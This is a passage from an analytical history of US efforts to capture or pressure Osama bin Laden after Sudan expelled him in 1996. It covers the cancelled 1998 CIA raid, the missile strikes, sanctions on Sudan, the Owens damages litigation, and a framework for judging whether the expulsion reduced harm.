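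The contacts included a group from several Pashtun tribes, whom CIA officers called "the tribals". They reported on bin Laden's movements, guards and living arrangements, and helped show that he was giving the Taliban large sums of money. The head of the Counterterrorist Center told CIA director George Tenet that the agency was close to following bin Laden in real time.

The United States had no diplomats or intelligence officers living in Afghanistan, so it relied almost entirely on Afghans to observe bin Laden. According to the 9/11 Commission's staff statement *Intelligence Policy*, no American working for the CIA had seen him there by the start of 2000. An unmanned Predator aircraft flew over the country 16 times that fall and at least twice filmed a tall man in white, surrounded by guards, whom some analysts took to be bin Laden.

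The CIA's Afghan agents, known as "the tribals", were more useful for reporting on bin Laden than for attacking him. Other sources confirmed much of their information, but it usually covered where he was or had been, not where he would be next. They claimed to have tried to ambush him at least four times in September and October 1998, but senior CIA officials doubted that any of these attempts had happened.

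Still, "Mike" had a point about whether the CIA could reach bin Laden. The State Department analysts who warned about Afghanistan that summer were also reasonable in judging what bin Laden could do there, and their judgment mattered more unless the CIA caught him.

### The plan to seize him

With no indictment and no country to receive him, the United States had no plan to seize bin Laden in Sudan. The 9/11 Commission's staff could not establish whether anyone had considered intercepting his plane when he left.

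In Afghanistan the CIA did develop a plan. At first it wanted Afghan tribal fighters working with it to ambush bin Laden on the road between Kandahar and his main home, Tarnak Farms. The fighters said they had tried and failed, but some officers suspected they had made this up. By the fall of 1997 the agency was planning a night raid on Tarnak Farms.

The compound had about 80 buildings behind a ten-foot wall, but it was a good target in some ways because it stood in open desert near Kandahar's airport, away from the city. CIA officers mapped it and identified the houses of bin Laden's wives and the one where he was most likely to sleep. The plan was for one group of tribals to overpower the guards, take bin Laden and drive him to a site in the desert. A second group would hide him for up to a month, then bring him to a landing strip, where a CIA plane would fly him to New York or an Arab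 country for trial. The delay was meant to hide the American role.

The CIA rehearsed the raid twice in the fall of 1997 and again in March 1998. The final rehearsal, from 20 to 24 May, spanned three time zones and included the FBI. The CIA set the raid for 23 June.

Gary Schroen, the lead CIA officer in the field, put the chance of capturing or killing bin Laden at about 40 percent. The Counterterrorist Center told the attorney general and the head of the FBI that the operation had about a 30 percent chance of success. These figures may be closer than they look, because Schroen counted bin Laden's death as a success, while Tenet defined success in his White House briefing as getting him out of Afghanistan. Mary Jo White, the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, left her own briefing thinking there was no chance of taking him alive.

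On 29 May "Mike" learned that the operation had been cancelled. He told the field that cabinet-level officials feared civilian deaths, worried about the tribals' safety, and expected recriminations if bin Laden died. James Pavitt, then the deputy head of operations, thought the raid looked a little like an assassination and disliked that it would cost several million dollars. Samuel Berger, by now the national security adviser, worried that an American jury would acquit bin Laden on the evidence available.

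Tenet told the 9/11 Commission that he had canceled the raid himself, on the advice of his senior operations officers, and Berger remembered it the same way. Others thought the White House had made the decision. The Commission's staff first wrote that a key official in the field had agreed the odds of success were too poor, but its final report quotes Schroen calling it the best plan the CIA would ever have for catching bin Laden in Afghanistan. Most of the people closest to the operation wanted to go ahead.

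The Saudis had also just offered an alternative. Crown Prince Abdullah promised Tenet that he would secretly try to get the Taliban to give bin Laden up. Tenet recommended putting other options aside in the meantime and said that the United States urgently needed an indictment. On 10 June 1998, a New York grand jury issued one under seal, charging bin Laden with conspiring to attack American defense installations. This was 12 days after the CIA canceled the raid and 13 days before the raid had been due to take place.

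Prosecutors could now put bin Laden on trial, which they could not have done in 1996. They made the charge public in November, and a new indictment by the Grand Jury (1998) added the embassy attacks, with 213 murder counts for Nairobi alone. By then, however, the United States had no serious prospect of bringing him to court.

### The missiles

After the embassy bombings, the CIA reported that several hundred militants, including bin Laden, would gather at a camp near Khost in eastern Afghanistan. On 20 August 1998 the US Navy fired cruise missiles at camps in the area and at a factory in Khartoum. The strikes killed 20 to 30 people in the camps and probably missed bin Laden by a few hours.

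The missiles had to cross Pakistan, so an American general went to Islamabad to assure the Pakistani army that the missiles were not Indian. Officials in Washington later wondered whether a Pakistani had warned the Taliban. UPI reported that American intelligence suggested Hamid Gul, a former head of Pakistan's military intelligence service, had done so, but it is unclear whether a warning saved bin Laden. An attack on him in Sudan would not have involved a third country so closely tied to his hosts.

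The US strikes made bin Laden harder to find. He began moving unpredictably between sleeping places and took on new bodyguards. The strikes may also have strengthened his position with the Taliban. Two Taliban religious leaders ruled that Muslims must protect him, according to cables published in Elias's *The Taliban File Part IV* (2004). Analysts at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research center, wrote in 1999 that the strikes might prove "to have done more harm than good", a judgment reprinted in the National Security Archive's *The Osama Bin Laden File* (2011).

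But the strikes also frightened some of the Taliban. Two days later, Mullah Omar telephoned the State Department and said he was open to talks about bin Laden. It was his only known direct conversation with an American official. That fall, American intelligence picked up arguments among the Taliban over whether bin Laden could stay. The threat of force may have swayed some of them, but it did not persuade Omar to give him up.

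### Why Omar was harder to pressure than Bashir

Sudan wanted to end its isolation. It had embassies abroad and a national airline, and it hoped to come off the American list of state sponsors of terrorism. Its officials were asking how to ease the pressure even before the Security Council had imposed any sanctions.

The Taliban had less to lose than Sudan. Only Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates recognized them as Afghanistan's government, and the United States had no embassy in Kabul that it could threaten to close. Adding them to the list of state sponsors of terrorism was awkward, because calling their regime a state would have come close to recognizing it. In July 1999, President Clinton instead issued an executive order that had much the same effect. The Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, refused to meet non-Muslims, cared little about foreign trade, and had at least one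 subordinate executed for opposing his policy on bin Laden.

The Taliban wanted diplomatic recognition. In March 1997 Mullah Ehsanullah Ehsan, a member of its inner council, told American diplomats that their refusal to recognize his government was the real problem. He also asked about bin Laden, "To where and how should he be expelled?", and pointed out that the Saudis had already driven him to Sudan and the Sudanese had driven him to Afghanistan. His answer was self-serving, but the United States had no good reply because it still had nowhere to send bin Laden.

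Washington was not pressing the Taliban very hard about bin Laden before August 1998. When a Taliban delegation visited in December 1997, he barely came up. The State Department's South Asia bureau, which had taken over responsibility for him when he moved to Afghanistan, was more concerned with the Afghan civil war and the danger of an Indian–Pakistani arms race. Some of its diplomats wanted to "give the Taliban a chance". Terrorism had been a much higher priority in dealings with Sudan. So the Taliban's refusals in this period are weak evidence that nobody could have changed their position.

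The later refusals are much stronger evidence. In the summer of 1998 the Saudi intelligence chief, Prince Turki bin Faisal, used offers and threats to get Omar to promise that bin Laden would go. Omar broke the promise in September, the two men shouted at each other, and Saudi Arabia suspended relations with one of the few governments that depended on its recognition. The Security Council added economic and travel sanctions in October 1999 and an arms embargo in December 2000. These were far heavier than the limits on diplomats and official visits it had imposed on Sudan over the Mubarak suspects, but they had no visible effect on Omar. At the end of 1999 his ministers voted unanimously to stand by bin Laden.

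The comparison is slightly unfair to the Taliban. Sudan only had to let bin Laden leave for a haven that suited him, while the Saudis wanted Omar to send him to face trial, which Sudan had never agreed to do either. But American officials also repeatedly asked the Taliban just to expel him, and Elias counts 33 American contacts with them about bin Laden before September 2001, all unsuccessful. The two hosts did differ, though probably by less than one would infer from the outcomes.

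Pakistan could have put more pressure on the Taliban than Washington could. It gave them military aid and controlled much of their oil and imports, and in June 1999 Clinton urged its prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, to use that control. Sharif instead offered a commando raid, but the plan ended when a coup removed him in October. The United States already had sanctions on Pakistan over its nuclear program, and Deputy Secretary of State Strobe Talbott thought the only penalties left would bankrupt a nuclear-armed country. When Sudan hosted bin Laden, it had no comparable patron for Washington to work through.

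### The chances that Washington passed up

Two of the advantages "Mike" saw in Afghanistan were real. The CIA had sources there who could find bin Laden, and he sometimes stayed in isolated places where an attack would endanger fewer bystanders. The United States learned about him from these sources but never managed to catch him with their help. Its failure to attack him in an isolated place is harder to judge, because officials had to act on uncertain reports.

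In December 1998 the CIA placed bin Laden in the governor's residence in Kandahar. The regional American commander predicted that a strike would cause well over 200 casualties, and Clinton's advisers decided against it. Later intelligence suggested that bin Laden had left before the missiles would have landed. In February 1999 he was at a desert camp near visitors from the United Arab Emirates, and officials feared killing a prince. In May, CIA sources followed him around Kandahar for five days and nights. Working-level officers thought this was the best chance they would ever have, but Tenet reportedly put the odds that the information was right at no better than even, and the United States had just bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake.

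By the end of 1999 the CIA rated its remaining options for capturing him as follows.

| Who would seize bin Laden | CIA's estimate | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Afghan tribal network | Less than 10% | Unlikely to attack a heavily guarded convoy or house |
| Team from Uzbekistan | Less than 10% | Not ready for about six months |
| Northern Alliance, the Taliban's main Afghan enemy | Less than 15% | Would act only if it suited its own interests |
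| US special forces | 95% if deployed | Less than a 5% chance of deployment |

Multiplying the two figures for the special forces gives a chance of less than 5 percent, the lowest in the table. To move them in, the United States would have needed bases in the region, and the president would have had to accept American casualties. Even after the embassy bombings, bin Laden had been responsible for fewer than 50 American deaths, and most officials did not yet think he justified such a risk.

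The canceled raid of 1998 therefore looks better in hindsight than anything that followed it. With a 30 percent chance of success, it would probably have failed, and failure might have killed women and children and driven bin Laden into hiding sooner. But doing nothing was also risky, and that risk was much harder to express as a percentage. The CIA had warned in its briefing papers that he would attack American interests "sooner or later" if nobody stopped him.

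In February 1999 the CIA proposed flying a U-2 spy plane over Afghanistan. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism official, objected that Pakistani intelligence would warn bin Laden and that he might flee to Iraq, where finding him would be "virtually impossible". American diplomats had urged Sudan to make bin Laden leave three years earlier, but Clarke now wanted him to stay in Afghanistan until the United States could get him.

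## What Sudan gained by the expulsion and what it still owed

By the end of May 1996 Sudan had done what the American ambassador was urging, but American pressure on it increased. The United States banned most trade with Sudan in November 1997, fired missiles at a factory in Khartoum in August 1998, and kept the country on its list of state sponsors of terrorism until December 2020. An American court also ordered Sudan to pay victims of the embassy bombings more than $10 billion in damages for helping al-Qaeda. Some of this would have happened whatever Sudan did with bin Laden, but there is little sign that Sudan gained anything lasting by expelling him.

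### A "largely tactical" step

About a year after bin Laden left, a Senate subcommittee questioned the Clinton administration about Sudan. George Moose, the assistant secretary of state for Africa, called the expulsion Sudan's "most significant action" in response to concerns about terrorism, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Sudan and Terrorism* (1997). Yet he considered Sudan's steps "largely tactical" and said bin Laden still had links to businesses in Sudan and ties to some leaders of the National Islamic Front.

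Expelling bin Laden could not resolve Moose's three other complaints: Sudan's support for rebels in neighboring countries, its human rights record, and its conduct of the civil war. The United States was also sending boots, tents and other nonlethal military equipment to Uganda, Ethiopia and Eritrea to help contain those rebels. President Clinton had authorized the aid in late 1995, but the first shipments did not reach Ethiopia and Eritrea until February 1997, nine months after the expulsion. Officials in Khartoum must have thought they had gained little by expelling him.

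Any reward would also have faced opposition in Congress. The subcommittee's chairman, John Ashcroft, complained that the administration was already too lenient. A 1996 law banned financial transactions with states on the terrorism list, but the administration's regulations let most of these transactions continue.

That November, in *Executive Order 13067*, Clinton (1997) blocked the Sudanese government's property in the United States and prohibited most trade, loans and transport between the two countries, with exceptions for donated food and medicine. In his *Message to the Congress on the National Emergency With Respect to Sudan*, Clinton (1997) cited Sudan's "continued provision of sanctuary and support for terrorist groups" and the same three complaints Moose had raised. He wanted to increase the pressure during peace talks in Nairobi, but was willing to consider an exception for gum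 arabic, which American importers could not get elsewhere.

Neither document mentions bin Laden's departure. The civil war and the rebels would have been grounds for the ban whether Sudan expelled him or surrendered him, so the ban was not a punishment for choosing expulsion. But any Sudanese official who had argued in 1996 that the expulsion would bring relief could point to none 18 months later.

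### The al-Shifa factory

The missile strike on Khartoum destroyed al-Shifa, a pharmaceutical factory, and killed a night watchman. American officials said that a soil sample from the site contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX, and that bin Laden had financial links to the plant.

The evidence soon looked weak. American officials had not known that a businessman named Salah Idris had bought the factory a few months earlier. The Treasury froze his accounts but released them in May 1999 after he sued. Sudan asked for a UN investigation of the site, which the United States opposed. Clinton and his senior advisers later told the 9/11 Commission that they still trusted the soil sample, but the commission found that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment. Nobody has fully explained the sample, so the CIA may have been right about the chemical,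 but the sample was still a weak basis for destroying a medicine factory.

In August 1998, 27 months after bin Laden left Sudan, the United States bombed the country in response to his attacks. That October, Clinton (1998) renewed the national emergency that was the legal basis for the trade ban, telling Congress that Sudan continued to support international terrorism.

### What stayed behind in Khartoum

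If al-Qaeda was still operating in Sudan, the Americans had a good reason to withhold relief. The D.C. Circuit reviewed the evidence in its 2017 *Owens* decision. In May 1997 the CIA wrote that Sudan was sending "mixed signals about cutting its terrorist ties". The president's daily intelligence brief reported in December 1998 that a bin Laden associate in Sudan was sending materials to al-Qaeda in Afghanistan. The State Department's annual terrorism reviews for 1998 and 2000 described Sudan as a safe haven for al-Qaeda members. Steven Simon, who worked on counterterrorism at the White House from 1995 to 1999, testified that the expulsion was a symbolic gesture that changed little.

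Sudan gave its own version in a report to the UN's Counter-Terrorism Committee, which Greenstock (2001) forwarded in *Letter dated 27 December 2001 from the Chairman of the Security Council*. The report said that Sudan had been closing and liquidating suspect companies since 1996, including bin Laden's construction company, Hijra, and another firm, Wadi al-Aqiq, and that the central bank had investigated whether he held shares in al-Shamal Islamic Bank and found nothing to confirm it. The report is careless, however, and dates the surrender of Carlos the Jackal to 1997, three years too late.

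The *Owens* trial judge, on the other hand, accepted that bin Laden had invested $50 million in al-Shamal. That figure is hard to reconcile with what his family paid him. But he could have held a smaller stake, and the judge also found that bin Laden and other al-Qaeda members had accounts there in their own names.

Some al-Qaeda members very likely stayed, and some business links lasted at least a year. It is much less clear how much they mattered or whether the government was still helping them. The daily brief mentions one associate, and the State Department used similar wording from year to year. The D.C. Circuit thought it implausible that Sudan had cut all ties in 1996 and then resumed them just after the bombings. That supports a fair inference that al-Qaeda members remained, but it does not show that Sudan was still providing passports, guards and customs exemptions.

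### The UN sanctions end without the suspects

Before al-Qaeda attacked the United States in September 2001, the Security Council had scheduled a discussion about lifting its sanctions on Sudan. It postponed the meeting on 13 September, according to MEES's *UN Delays Discussion On Lifting Sudan Sanctions In Wake Of US Attacks* (2001). The attacks therefore did not start the process, though they may have made the United States more willing to allow the sanctions to be lifted.

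The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1372 (2001)* ended the measures against Sudan on 28 September 2001 and canceled a flight ban that had never taken effect. It passed by fourteen votes to none, with the United States abstaining. Sudan had not surrendered any of the three suspects in the attempt on Mubarak's life.

The American ambassador, James Cunningham, called this "not satisfactory" but said Sudan had taken "substantial steps" to meet the Council's demands, according to International Information Programs' *U.S. Statement on Sudan Sanctions* (2001). The United States, Egypt and Ethiopia believed the suspects had left Sudan, and Egypt and Ethiopia had asked the Council to lift the sanctions. Sudan had also arrested some extremists and was in serious talks with Washington about terrorism. In the United Nations' *Press encounter after Security Council formal meeting on Sudan*, Secretary-General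 Kofi Annan also cited Sudan's compliance and the letters from Egypt and Ethiopia.

In 1997 Moose said that Washington would hold Sudan responsible for the suspects even if it had let them leave, but four years later their departure helped to excuse Sudan. The Council never settled the legal argument between Britain and France about a host's duty after a suspect leaves, but in practice the demand lapsed without Sudan meeting it.

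Cunningham also urged Sudan to take "every step to expel terrorists and deny them safe haven". Seventeen days after the September 11 attacks, the United States was still asking Sudan to expel terrorists without saying where they should go.

### Nineteen more years on the terrorism list

Khartoum hoped that Washington would now lift its own sanctions and take Sudan off the terrorism list, according to Al Bawaba's *Sudan hopes to return to global fold after UN sanctions lifted* (2001). It had some reason to hope, since an American security team had come to Sudan in 2000 to work on counterterrorism, and Sudan's report to the UN described two years of cooperation. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that the CIA flew Sudan's intelligence chief, Salah Gosh, to Washington for talks in April 2005.

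In September 2003 Sudan's foreign minister said the Americans had agreed to remove Sudan from the terrorism blacklist and that only the timing remained to be settled, according to the Sudan Tribune's *US to strike Sudan from terrorism blacklist*. By then the government was fighting a new war in Darfur, in western Sudan, where its forces and allied militias killed large numbers of civilians. In 2006 President George W. Bush expanded the national emergency because of that war. The United States lifted most of the trade ban in October 2017, partly because of Sudan's cooperation on terrorism, but it extended the emergency again at the end of that month, according to JURIST's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Sudan* (2017).

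Sudan eventually got relief for helping the United States against terrorism, mainly by sharing intelligence and making arrests from about 2000 onward. The conflict in Darfur delayed that relief by many years. The expulsion may have made the cooperation easier to begin, since Washington was unlikely to work with a government that still hosted bin Laden.

### "We expelled him two years earlier"

Foreign states are normally immune from lawsuits in American courts, but in a law dated 24 April 1996 Congress let American victims sue a state on the terrorism list if its "material support" for terrorists caused a death or injury. Bin Laden flew out of Khartoum 25 days later. Sudan can hardly have considered the law when it agreed to invite him, and probably gave it little thought when it expelled him.

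Victims of the embassy bombings first sued Sudan in October 2001. They had to show that Sudan's support was a proximate cause of the attacks, meaning that it was a substantial factor in the events leading to the bombings and that the bombings were a reasonably foreseeable result. Sudan argued that it had broken the chain of causation by expelling bin Laden two years before the attacks.

The D.C. Circuit rejected the argument that the expulsion ended Sudan's liability in 2008, when it considered only whether the victims' allegations were sufficient, and again in 2017, after the trial judge had heard evidence. It doubted that Sudan had cut all ties with al-Qaeda, but held that Sudan would be liable even if it had, because the expulsion "did not undo the support Sudan provided in the previous years". While based in Sudan, al-Qaeda had recruited members, learned from more experienced groups and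 set up the cells in Kenya and Tanzania. The court cited another appeals court's earlier finding that a two-year gap was far too short to end liability.

Sudan also argued that nobody could have foreseen the attacks when it invited bin Laden in 1991. The court replied that Sudan had been inviting well-known terrorist groups at the time, and that it kept helping al-Qaeda after members boasted of killing American soldiers in Somalia in 1993. The victims did not need to prove that Sudan knew about the embassy plot, and the court acknowledged that no evidence suggested that Sudan did. Money and other support can free up resources for an attack even when the supporter does not know about the attack.

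This convincingly answers Sudan's main argument, because sending bin Laden to Afghanistan did not undo the preparation he had done in Khartoum. But the decision is less reliable as a history of the plot, since nobody had contested the victims' evidence. One expert suggested that the expulsion might have sped up the bombings, because al-Qaeda no longer had to fear American reprisals against bin Laden at a known address in Sudan. That is possible, but it fits poorly with al-Qaeda's troubles after the move.

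Sudan also refused an American request in 1996 for information about bin Laden's contacts, and the court wrote that this refusal "certainly qualifies as material support". By that reasoning, a host that expels someone but withholds what it knows about their network can still add to its liability.

Victims also sued the bank BNP Paribas over its dealings with Sudan, but the D.C. Circuit (2018) dismissed the case because they had not plausibly alleged that the bank caused their injuries. The bank was a step further from the bombers than Sudan, which had dealt with al-Qaeda directly.

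### The bill and the settlement

The trial court awarded more than $10.2 billion against Sudan, according to a summary of the D.C. Circuit case. About $4.3 billion of this was punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter rather than compensate victims. Congress had authorized such damages against foreign states only in 2008, ten years after the bombings. The D.C. Circuit struck them out because it found that Congress had not clearly stated that the change applied to earlier conduct.

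The Supreme Court disagreed in May 2020, ruling 8–0 in *Opati v. Republic of Sudan* that Congress had meant to allow punitive damages for past attacks. *Supreme Court Permits Retroactive Punitive Damages Against Sudan in Terrorism Cases* (Congressional Research Service, 2020) explains the decision. The justices sent the case back and told the appeals court to reconsider punitive damages for claims under state law, according to Howe's *Opinion analysis* (2020), although some accounts reported that they had upheld the whole $4.3 billion. The BBC put the reinstated amount at about $800 million, in a report summarized by the legal news digest Legalbrief.

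Sudan had separately asked the justices to review the ruling on causation, as SCOTUSblog's *Sudan v. Owens* shows. *Opati* dealt only with punitive damages, so it did not help Sudan on causation.

By then Sudan's army had removed Bashir, and a civilian-led transitional government badly wanted to come off the terrorism list. The Trump administration made compensation a condition, and Sudan agreed to pay $335 million for victims of the embassy bombings, the attack on the USS *Cole*, and the 2008 murder of an American aid official in Khartoum. The United States removed Sudan from the list on 14 December 2020, and later that month Congress restored most of its immunity from terrorism lawsuits.

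The payment was about 3 percent of the damages in the embassy cases alone, but it was still a heavy burden for a poor country whose government had not invited bin Laden. The administration had also pressed Sudan to normalize relations with Israel, and Sudan agreed that October. The law on delisting required Sudan to have given no support to terrorism for six months and to promise to give none in future. Sudan probably met that test well before 2020, so the timing of its delisting seems to have depended more on money and politics than on its conduct.

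### The September 11 claims

Congress allowed one large group of claims to continue. At the insistence of Democratic senators Chuck Schumer and Bob Menendez, the December 2020 law did not restore Sudan's immunity from lawsuits by September 11 families that were already pending in a federal court in New York. The $335 million did not cover those claims.

That litigation was still active in 2026. The court issued partial default judgments against the Taliban in March, listed in the Federal Judicial Center's *Partial Default Judgments Against the Taliban* (2026), and against Iran in May, in Daniels's ruling, *Partial Default Judgments Against Iran* (2026). Courts issue default judgments when defendants do not defend themselves, so these rulings are little guide to Sudan's case, because Sudan has contested the claims against it.

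The families can use the reasoning in *Owens*, since Sudan sheltered al-Qaeda while the group was building the organization that later attacked the United States. But causation looks harder to prove, because more than five years passed between the expulsion and September 11, and the plot took shape after al-Qaeda had moved to Afghanistan. Even if the families win, Sudan has been in a new civil war since April 2023 and would struggle to pay a large judgment.

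### What another host could learn

The penalties Sudan faced after May 1996 had different grounds, and expelling bin Laden could satisfy only some of them.

| Penalty | Stated grounds | Could the expulsion help? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN diplomatic sanctions | Failure to surrender three suspects; support for terrorists | Only on support for terrorists | Ended in 2001 without the suspects |
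| US trade ban | Terrorism, regional rebels, civil war, human rights | Only on terrorism | Mostly lifted in 2017 |
| US terrorism list | Support for several militant groups | In part | Removed in 2020 |
| Embassy-bombing damages | Support for al-Qaeda before the attacks | Not for support already given | Settled in 2020 |
| September 11 claims | Alleged support for al-Qaeda | Not for support already given | Preserved by Congress in 2020 |

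Washington reasonably refused full relief for incomplete compliance, since Sudan still had militants on its territory and had not surrendered the Mubarak suspects. But Washington offered almost no partial relief either, so another government could conclude that expelling someone was hardly worth the trouble. That government would have reason to surrender the person instead only if it expected surrender to earn more, and Sudan's experience after surrendering Carlos gave it little reason to expect that. The end of the UN sanctions set an even worse example, because Sudan got relief after the suspects had disappeared.

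The damages gave hosts a good reason to surrender an actor rather than expel them to another haven. A host cannot take back support it has already given, so it can avoid paying for a later attack only by helping to prevent it, and surrender is more likely to do that than expulsion. This incentive came too late to influence Sudan, whose leaders could not have known in May 1996 how large the damages would be.

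The law could also have given the Americans something to bargain with. In 2020 Congress restored Sudan's immunity from lawsuits as part of a deal for money, and in principle it could have offered the same protection in exchange for custody of a suspect. But in the spring of 1996 the exception to immunity had only just been created, and no victim had yet sued Sudan.

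## How to judge whether moving an actor is a success

American diplomats asked Sudan to make bin Laden leave, and he left. Five years later al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. People who argue about whether the expulsion was a success usually have one of four standards in mind:

- Compliance: the host did what the pursuing states asked.
- Custody: the actor ended up in the hands of a state that would hold or try them.
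- Harm: the total harm to expect from the actor was lower than if they had stayed.
- Foresight: the decision was sound, given what officials knew or could easily have found out at the time.

The expulsion largely met the compliance standard and failed the custody standard. It probably reduced harm for about two years but increased it over five. Judged on foresight, officials had good reason to press for expulsion when nobody would take custody of bin Laden, but they should have thought harder about where he would go.

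### Compliance and custody

Sudan met Washington's main request about bin Laden by expelling him. *State Dept. Says It Warned About bin Laden in 1996* (Lichtblau, 2005) quotes Adam Ereli, a State Department spokesman, who later defended the policy by saying that in 1996 "the question was getting him out of Sudan."

Sudan did not comply fully. It refused to tell the Americans about bin Laden's contacts, and Turabi may have thought of the expulsion as temporary. *New Information from Clinton Administration on Osama bin Laden* (Fitton, 2008) quotes a passage from State Department papers that Judicial Watch, a conservative legal group, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. According to the passage, Turabi agreed to the expulsion on condition that bin Laden could return, and he and Bashir hoped bin Laden would use false documents and provincial airports to avoid publicity. This fits Gutbi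 al-Mahdi's recollection that Turabi had consented. There is no sign that bin Laden went back, but Sudan may have been offering less than the Americans thought.

Compliance is easy to check, but the pursuing states can make it easy to achieve by asking for very little. Custody is a harder test. President Clinton's 1995 directive on terrorism, quoted by the 9/11 Commission's staff, committed the United States to "apprehend and prosecute, or assist other governments to prosecute" people who carried out or planned attacks. Helping another government prosecute did not require an American indictment, so the expulsion fell short of Washington's declared policy.

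The custody standard also has weaknesses. It counts leaving bin Laden free in Khartoum and leaving him free in Jalalabad as equal failures, although he might have been much more dangerous in one city than in the other. It also doesn't account for what happens to a prisoner afterwards, so the quiet Saudi execution that one American official fantasized about would have counted as a success.

### Adding up the harm

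The harm standard compares the new haven with what would have happened if the actor had stayed. Let N be the harm expected in the new haven in a given year, and S the harm expected in the same year had the actor stayed in the old one. Over T years, the effect of the move is the sum of the yearly differences:

(N₁ − S₁) + (N₂ − S₂) + … + (N_T − S_T)

Expected harm is harm multiplied by its probability, so a 10 percent chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people counts as 100 deaths. If the total change in expected harm is negative, the move reduced harm.

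Suppose, using invented numbers, an actor would do 10 units of harm a year in the old haven. In the new one, they do 2 units a year for two years while they rebuild, and then 20 a year.

| Years since the move | Total harm in the new haven | Total harm had the actor stayed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | −8 |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | −16 |
| 3 | 24 | 30 | −6 |
| 4 | 44 | 40 | +4 |
| 5 | 64 | 50 | +14 |

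The move looks best after two years, just before the actor recovers. It breaks even after about 3.6 years, and by the fifth year it has clearly made things worse. A May 1998 review of bin Laden's expulsion would have come at a similar point. Al-Qaeda had carried out no major operation of its own since leaving Sudan, and the embassy bombings were less than three months away.

The harm the actor would have done in the old haven is the hardest part to estimate, because nobody observes it. Sudan was already restricting bin Laden before he left. If harm in the old haven had fallen by 2 units a year, from 10 in the first year to 2 in the fifth, total harm after three years would be the same with or without the move. After five years it would be 64 units with the move and 30 without it.

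On the other hand, bin Laden might have left anyway. According to EBSCO, he had threatened earlier in 1996 to leave Sudan and take his money and businesses with him. The 9/11 Commission thought he may no longer have felt safe there, since he had survived at least one assassination attempt and blamed the Egyptians, the Saudis or both. If he would have moved to Afghanistan a year later without American pressure, the yearly harm without the expulsion would have been 10, 2, 2, 20 and 20, or 54 in total. The expulsion would then have added 10 units over five years instead of 14.

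A move can also make the actor easier to catch. Michael Scheuer led the CIA's bin Laden unit from 1996 to 1999 and must be the "Mike" of the 9/11 Commission's account. He told Lichtblau that many on the agency's operational side expected a better chance of killing bin Laden in Afghanistan, because the Sudanese government protected him. In the example, suppose the pursuing states have some chance of catching the actor at the end of the second year, and that catching him would end the harm. The move then breaks even over five years if that chance is about 23 percent, and over ten years if it is 40 percent. The CIA gave its canceled 1998 raid about a 30 percent chance, which is between the two.

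A chance to act against an actor who has been moved counts toward success only if somebody is prepared to take it. Scheuer thought the United States had ended up with "the worst possibility", in which bin Laden was in Afghanistan and nobody acted.

In the real case, the answer depends mostly on September 11. Al-Qaeda could probably have bombed the embassies from Sudan, in which case those deaths don't affect the comparison. But if the move to Afghanistan made an attack on the scale of September 11 only ten percentage points more likely, it added about 300 expected deaths, more than the 241 people al-Qaeda killed at the embassies and on the USS *Cole*. Ten points seems a cautious assumption, given how much al-Qaeda gained from the Afghan camps, so the expulsion probably increased harm over five years. This estimate still depends on a judgment about what would have happened without the expulsion,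 and someone who thinks the hijackings could have been organized just as well from Khartoum would reach a different answer.

The judgment also depends on whose losses count. The American debate has mostly been about attacks on Americans. A full count would include deaths in the civil wars that bin Laden supported in Sudan and Afghanistan, but nobody has tried to estimate how many of those he was responsible for.

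### What else Washington could have done

In the spring of 1996 there were, at least on paper, four alternatives to simply making bin Laden leave.

| Alternative | What it needed | What Washington had |
|---|---|---|
| Leave him in Sudan under watch | Honest Sudanese reports and Americans in Khartoum to check them | An offer it distrusted and no resident diplomats |
| Custody in a third country | A government willing to hold him and Sudan's help in delivering him | Several refusals and one government that was apparently interested |
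| Interception during the flight | Advance notice of the date and route, and somewhere to take him | "Very spotty" reports and no charge against him |
| Expulsion with a plan for the next haven | A forecast of where he would go and influence over that place | Analysts who knew his history but little influence in Afghanistan |

Leaving bin Laden in Khartoum would have kept Sudan's existing limits on him, including the ban on denouncing his enemies in public. But Washington would have had to work with a government it was trying to isolate. Gellman said in the lecture summarized by Princeton University that Clinton's foreign policy advisers preferred isolating Sudan to reforming it. Carney told Rose, in the article reprinted by Somaliland Sun, that the CIA had vetted its reports on Sudan badly and that American intelligence there "became politicized". If he was right, better information from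 Khartoum might have changed few minds in Washington. Surveillance in Khartoum could also have missed the cell in Nairobi, which needed little from Sudan.

Custody abroad would probably have reduced harm the most. An unnamed American counterterrorism official said in October 2001 that if the United States had been able to "roll up" bin Laden in 1996, September 11 would probably never have happened, according to the Mail & Guardian. This is plausible, since Khalid Sheikh Mohammed took his idea for the attacks to bin Laden. But the official's claim compares expulsion with imprisonment, so it does not show that bin Laden would have done less harm if he had stayed free in Sudan, although people often use regret that he was not imprisoned to argue that expelling him was a mistake.

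The difficulty was finding a country that would jail bin Laden. The Clinton Library's *Usama bin Ladin* states that Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Jordan all refused to hold him in custody. The library does not date each refusal, but if Egypt's came that spring, Egypt was probably not the unnamed country that showed interest. It is hard to tell whether that country's interest gave Washington a real opportunity or was only politeness.

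An interception looks much less realistic. The best place for one would have been the refueling stop in the United Arab Emirates, because nobody would have had to force down an airliner carrying bin Laden's family. The Emirates would still have had to arrest, at very short notice, a man no American court had charged, and then find another government to take him. The Americans would also have needed to know about the flight in advance, but Sudan told them only after it had landed.

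Expulsion with a plan would have been the easiest of the four to arrange. Afghanistan was an obvious place for bin Laden to go, because he had no Saudi citizenship, few governments wanted him, and he had friends there from the war against the Soviets. American pressure on other governments to turn him away made him more likely to settle in a place like Afghanistan, with no government Washington could persuade. According to the Clinton Library, an Islamabad newspaper reported in March 1997 that nobody would take bin Laden, not even Iran, because of American influence.

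American officials could have made the flight details and passenger list part of the deal with Sudan, approached Pakistan before bin Laden flew, and given one office responsibility for him after he landed. Instead, he became a matter for the State Department's South Asia bureau, whose region the government generally treated as a low priority. One diplomat told the 9/11 Commission that the United States had "no policy" on Afghanistan at the time.

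By 1997 American diplomats were asking for bin Laden to be expelled to a country where he could face charges, a condition missing from their request to Sudan a year earlier. The condition made no difference to the Taliban, which is a reason to doubt that a plan in 1996 would have achieved much. But bin Laden's first hosts in Afghanistan were a provincial council that cared about trade, and they might have been easier to influence than Mullah Omar.

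### The warning of July 1996

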